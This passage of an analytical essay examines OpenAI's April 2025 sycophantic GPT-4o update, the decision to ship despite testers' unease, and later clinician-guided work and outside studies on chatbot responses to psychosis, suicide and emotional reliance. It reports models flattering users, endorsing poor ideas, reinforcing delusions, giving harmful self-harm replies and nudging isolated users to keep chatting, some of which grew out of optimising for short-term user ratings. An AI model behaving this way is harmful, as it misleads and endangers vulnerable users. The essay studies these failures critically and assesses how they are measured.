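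The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal review. The difference matters because a company can write a test much more quickly for a fault someone has named than for a vague sense of unease.

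OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured it, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users soon complained, and ChatGPT told one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. That version also flattered people, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

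OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an earlier trial with volunteers.

### What Meehl's rule would have advised

It seems Meehl's successors would have told OpenAI to release the model, because the company had systematic data from users against a few specialists' impressions, and specialists seldom do better than a formula. This advice would have been right for the question the A/B test answered, which was whether users would like the model. A tester is unlikely to predict that more accurately than users' own ratings do.

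In Meehl's comparisons, the clinician and the formula predicted the same outcome. OpenAI's testers objected to behavior that could earn high ratings and still be bad for the user, so the disagreement was about what to measure, not how to predict ratings. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes an experiment that supports the testers' view. Stanford researchers asked more than 1,000 volunteers to discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of them modified to be less agreeable. People who got sycophantic replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated those replies more highly and said they were more likely to ask the chatbot for advice again. A larger A/B test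 would therefore have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

The testers' warning also differs from Meehl's broken leg, which is an unusual fact about one case. The testers had noticed a tendency that could affect any conversation, and no record of users' ratings would have corrected for it.

Meehl's advice to count both hits and misses still applies. OpenAI does not report how often its testers disliked a version that turned out to be fine, and people remember the warnings that came true. GPT-4o had gone through only five major updates in a year, so even a complete record would have been short.

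Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 updates, they will object to 8 that are harmful and 18 that are not, so more than two-thirds of their objections will be false alarms. It may still be worth acting on them. If delaying a good update costs $c$ and releasing a harmful one costs $H$, a delay pays on average when

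$$8H > 18c, \quad \text{or} \quad H > 2.25c.$$

With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a few days' delay would probably have met that condition. Cancelling every update that a tester disliked would have far greater drawbacks than a short delay. The delay would also have given OpenAI time to find out who was right, for example by writing a hundred conversations in which the user is plainly mistaken and counting how often each version agreed with the user.

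### What the clinicians did

By November 2025, the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. Until that year, OpenAI's investigators had looked for things like fraud and foreign influence campaigns, but the company had not searched conversations for signs of psychological distress.

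According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI next drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, took part in at least one of several tasks.

OpenAI first defined the problem by writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad responses. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and clinicians endorsed the focus on psychosis and mania. OpenAI does not say that clinicians wrote the definitions.

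Clinicians wrote ideal responses to sample messages. OpenAI also published examples of what it teaches the model, without saying who wrote them. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges his fear, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests a calming exercise, such as naming five things he can see. It then asks whether he could talk to a professional or a friend.

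Psychiatrists and psychologists next compared more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 model and earlier models. Members of the network also helped produce tests that OpenAI runs before releasing new models. The table gives the results.

| Type of conversation | Drop in undesired responses in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Drop according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August and October |
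|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

### How far to trust the reductions

The automated scores show the largest gains but are the weakest evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models did the grading, and the company built the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance, around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Choosing such cases makes the tests usefully hard, but it also favours a new model, because the tests concentrate on the old models' faults and may miss faults that only the new model has.

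In the first row of the table, the failure rate on the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. Clinicians saw a drop of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was older and probably worse. The two tests may have used different conversations, which could explain the difference. Or the model may have learned to satisfy OpenAI's written definitions better than it learned to satisfy clinicians.

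The figures for actual use depend on detecting rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users, or 700 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI itself warns of this problem and says that small differences in method can change its numbers considerably.

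The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. As with the eye doctors' grades, chance agreement can inflate this figure when one verdict is much more common. OpenAI does not report what share of responses the clinicians found undesirable. Two clinicians who each marked a fifth of responses undesirable at random would agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if they each marked half.

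No figure isolates the clinicians' contribution. OpenAI retrained the model, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The clinicians also worked on several stages at once. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on definitions that its staff wrote without clinicians' review.

Outsiders had other doubts. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, on AI companies' tendency to publish material that makes them look good. Platformer criticised one of OpenAI's sample replies, written for a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply recommends human company but ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier, which invites the user to praise the chatbot and carry on. Anyone can check this objection by reading the reply, which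 OpenAI chose as an example of a good answer.

### Tests by other researchers

The most careful outside test took place in August 2025, before the October update, so it shows how large the problem was but not whether the clinicians' work helped. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages with signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. With GPT-5, the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 9 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o and 43 times for the free version. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the ranking of the three versions is less certain than the finding that all of them did badly.

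Later models seem less likely to encourage delusions. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o scored 45.1 for attributing grand significance to what a user said, compared with 6.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores for simple positive affirmation fell much less, from 88.6 to 61.7. 404 Media reports on another test, which used conversations of up to 116 turns. In that test, GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safest.

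Results for self-harm are less encouraging. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares several models with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. On one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% for its successor GPT-5.1, 29% for the later GPT-5.2, and 0.4% for Ash. A company's newer models can evidently improve on one kind of distress and get worse on another.

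In November and December 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who gradually loses touch with reality (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). One version of GPT-5.1 began to treat the messages as a possible mental health problem on day 7 and another on day 14, while GPT-4o took until day 22. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the user to spend less time with the chatbot, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 23 of the 30 days.

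Each model had only one conversation, and psychology students did the rating. Still, the result resembles OpenAI's sample reply about the aircraft, which suggests seeking help but also says "Let's keep talking", so GPT-5.1 may have been doing roughly what OpenAI wanted. Sterna and colleagues regard staying in the conversation as a failure to protect the user, but someone who worries that an isolated person will close the window and talk to nobody might disagree.

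### Whether clinicians want the same thing

Psychiatrists disagree about questions like this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session practising with the scales together. Depending on the quality, only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide, where a mistake could do the most harm, and less about those on attention disorders.

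One quality the three psychiatrists rated was how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first asked whether a response could hurt someone, while another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the three holds.

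Some of this disagreement would disappear if psychiatrists chose between two responses instead of scoring each one, because a strict rater and a lenient one can prefer the same answer. Spelling out the criteria can also help. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers consulted mental health professionals to write criteria for responding to psychosis, and raters applied them with almost perfect agreement. By contrast, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was, and their ratings correlated only .41 with each other.

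Raters can apply a criterion consistently even if many psychiatrists would have chosen a different one. The people who write definitions like OpenAI's therefore settle some clinical disputes in advance for every user.

### From an impression to a measure

In April, testers' judgment revealed that a measure was missing. In October, OpenAI and its clinicians turned judgment about good responses into tests that a computer can run on every new model. Such a test is much harder to dismiss than a remark that a model feels off, and nobody has to argue for it each time. But it finds only the problems its writers thought of, so a company that relies on it still needs people who talk to the model and notice new ones.

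OpenAI's later work shows one such gap. A harmless-looking request can mean something different if the user mentioned suicide in another conversation last week, and a test based on single conversations will miss this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry such information from one conversation to the next. Clinicians advised on when the system should write a note and how long the note should stay relevant. In OpenAI's internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

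Platformer had hoped for follow-up data on whether fewer users were coming to harm, but OpenAI's 2026 account reports only how the model responds. Hospital records could provide an independent measure. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found a high number of cases after GPT-4o's release, but its design could not establish that the model caused them. The researchers recommend following patients over time with access to their chat logs.

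Better measures also compete with other goals. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *New York Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its work with clinicians, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Clinicians can tell a company how a reply might harm someone who is losing touch with reality, but its managers decide how much growth to give up to prevent that harm.

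Courts may influence that decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August, and Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that their case will bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that many of their accusations resemble claims that Meta had settled in August. The accusations against OpenAI are unproven, but a verdict against the company would give it a financial reason to listen the next time its testers object.
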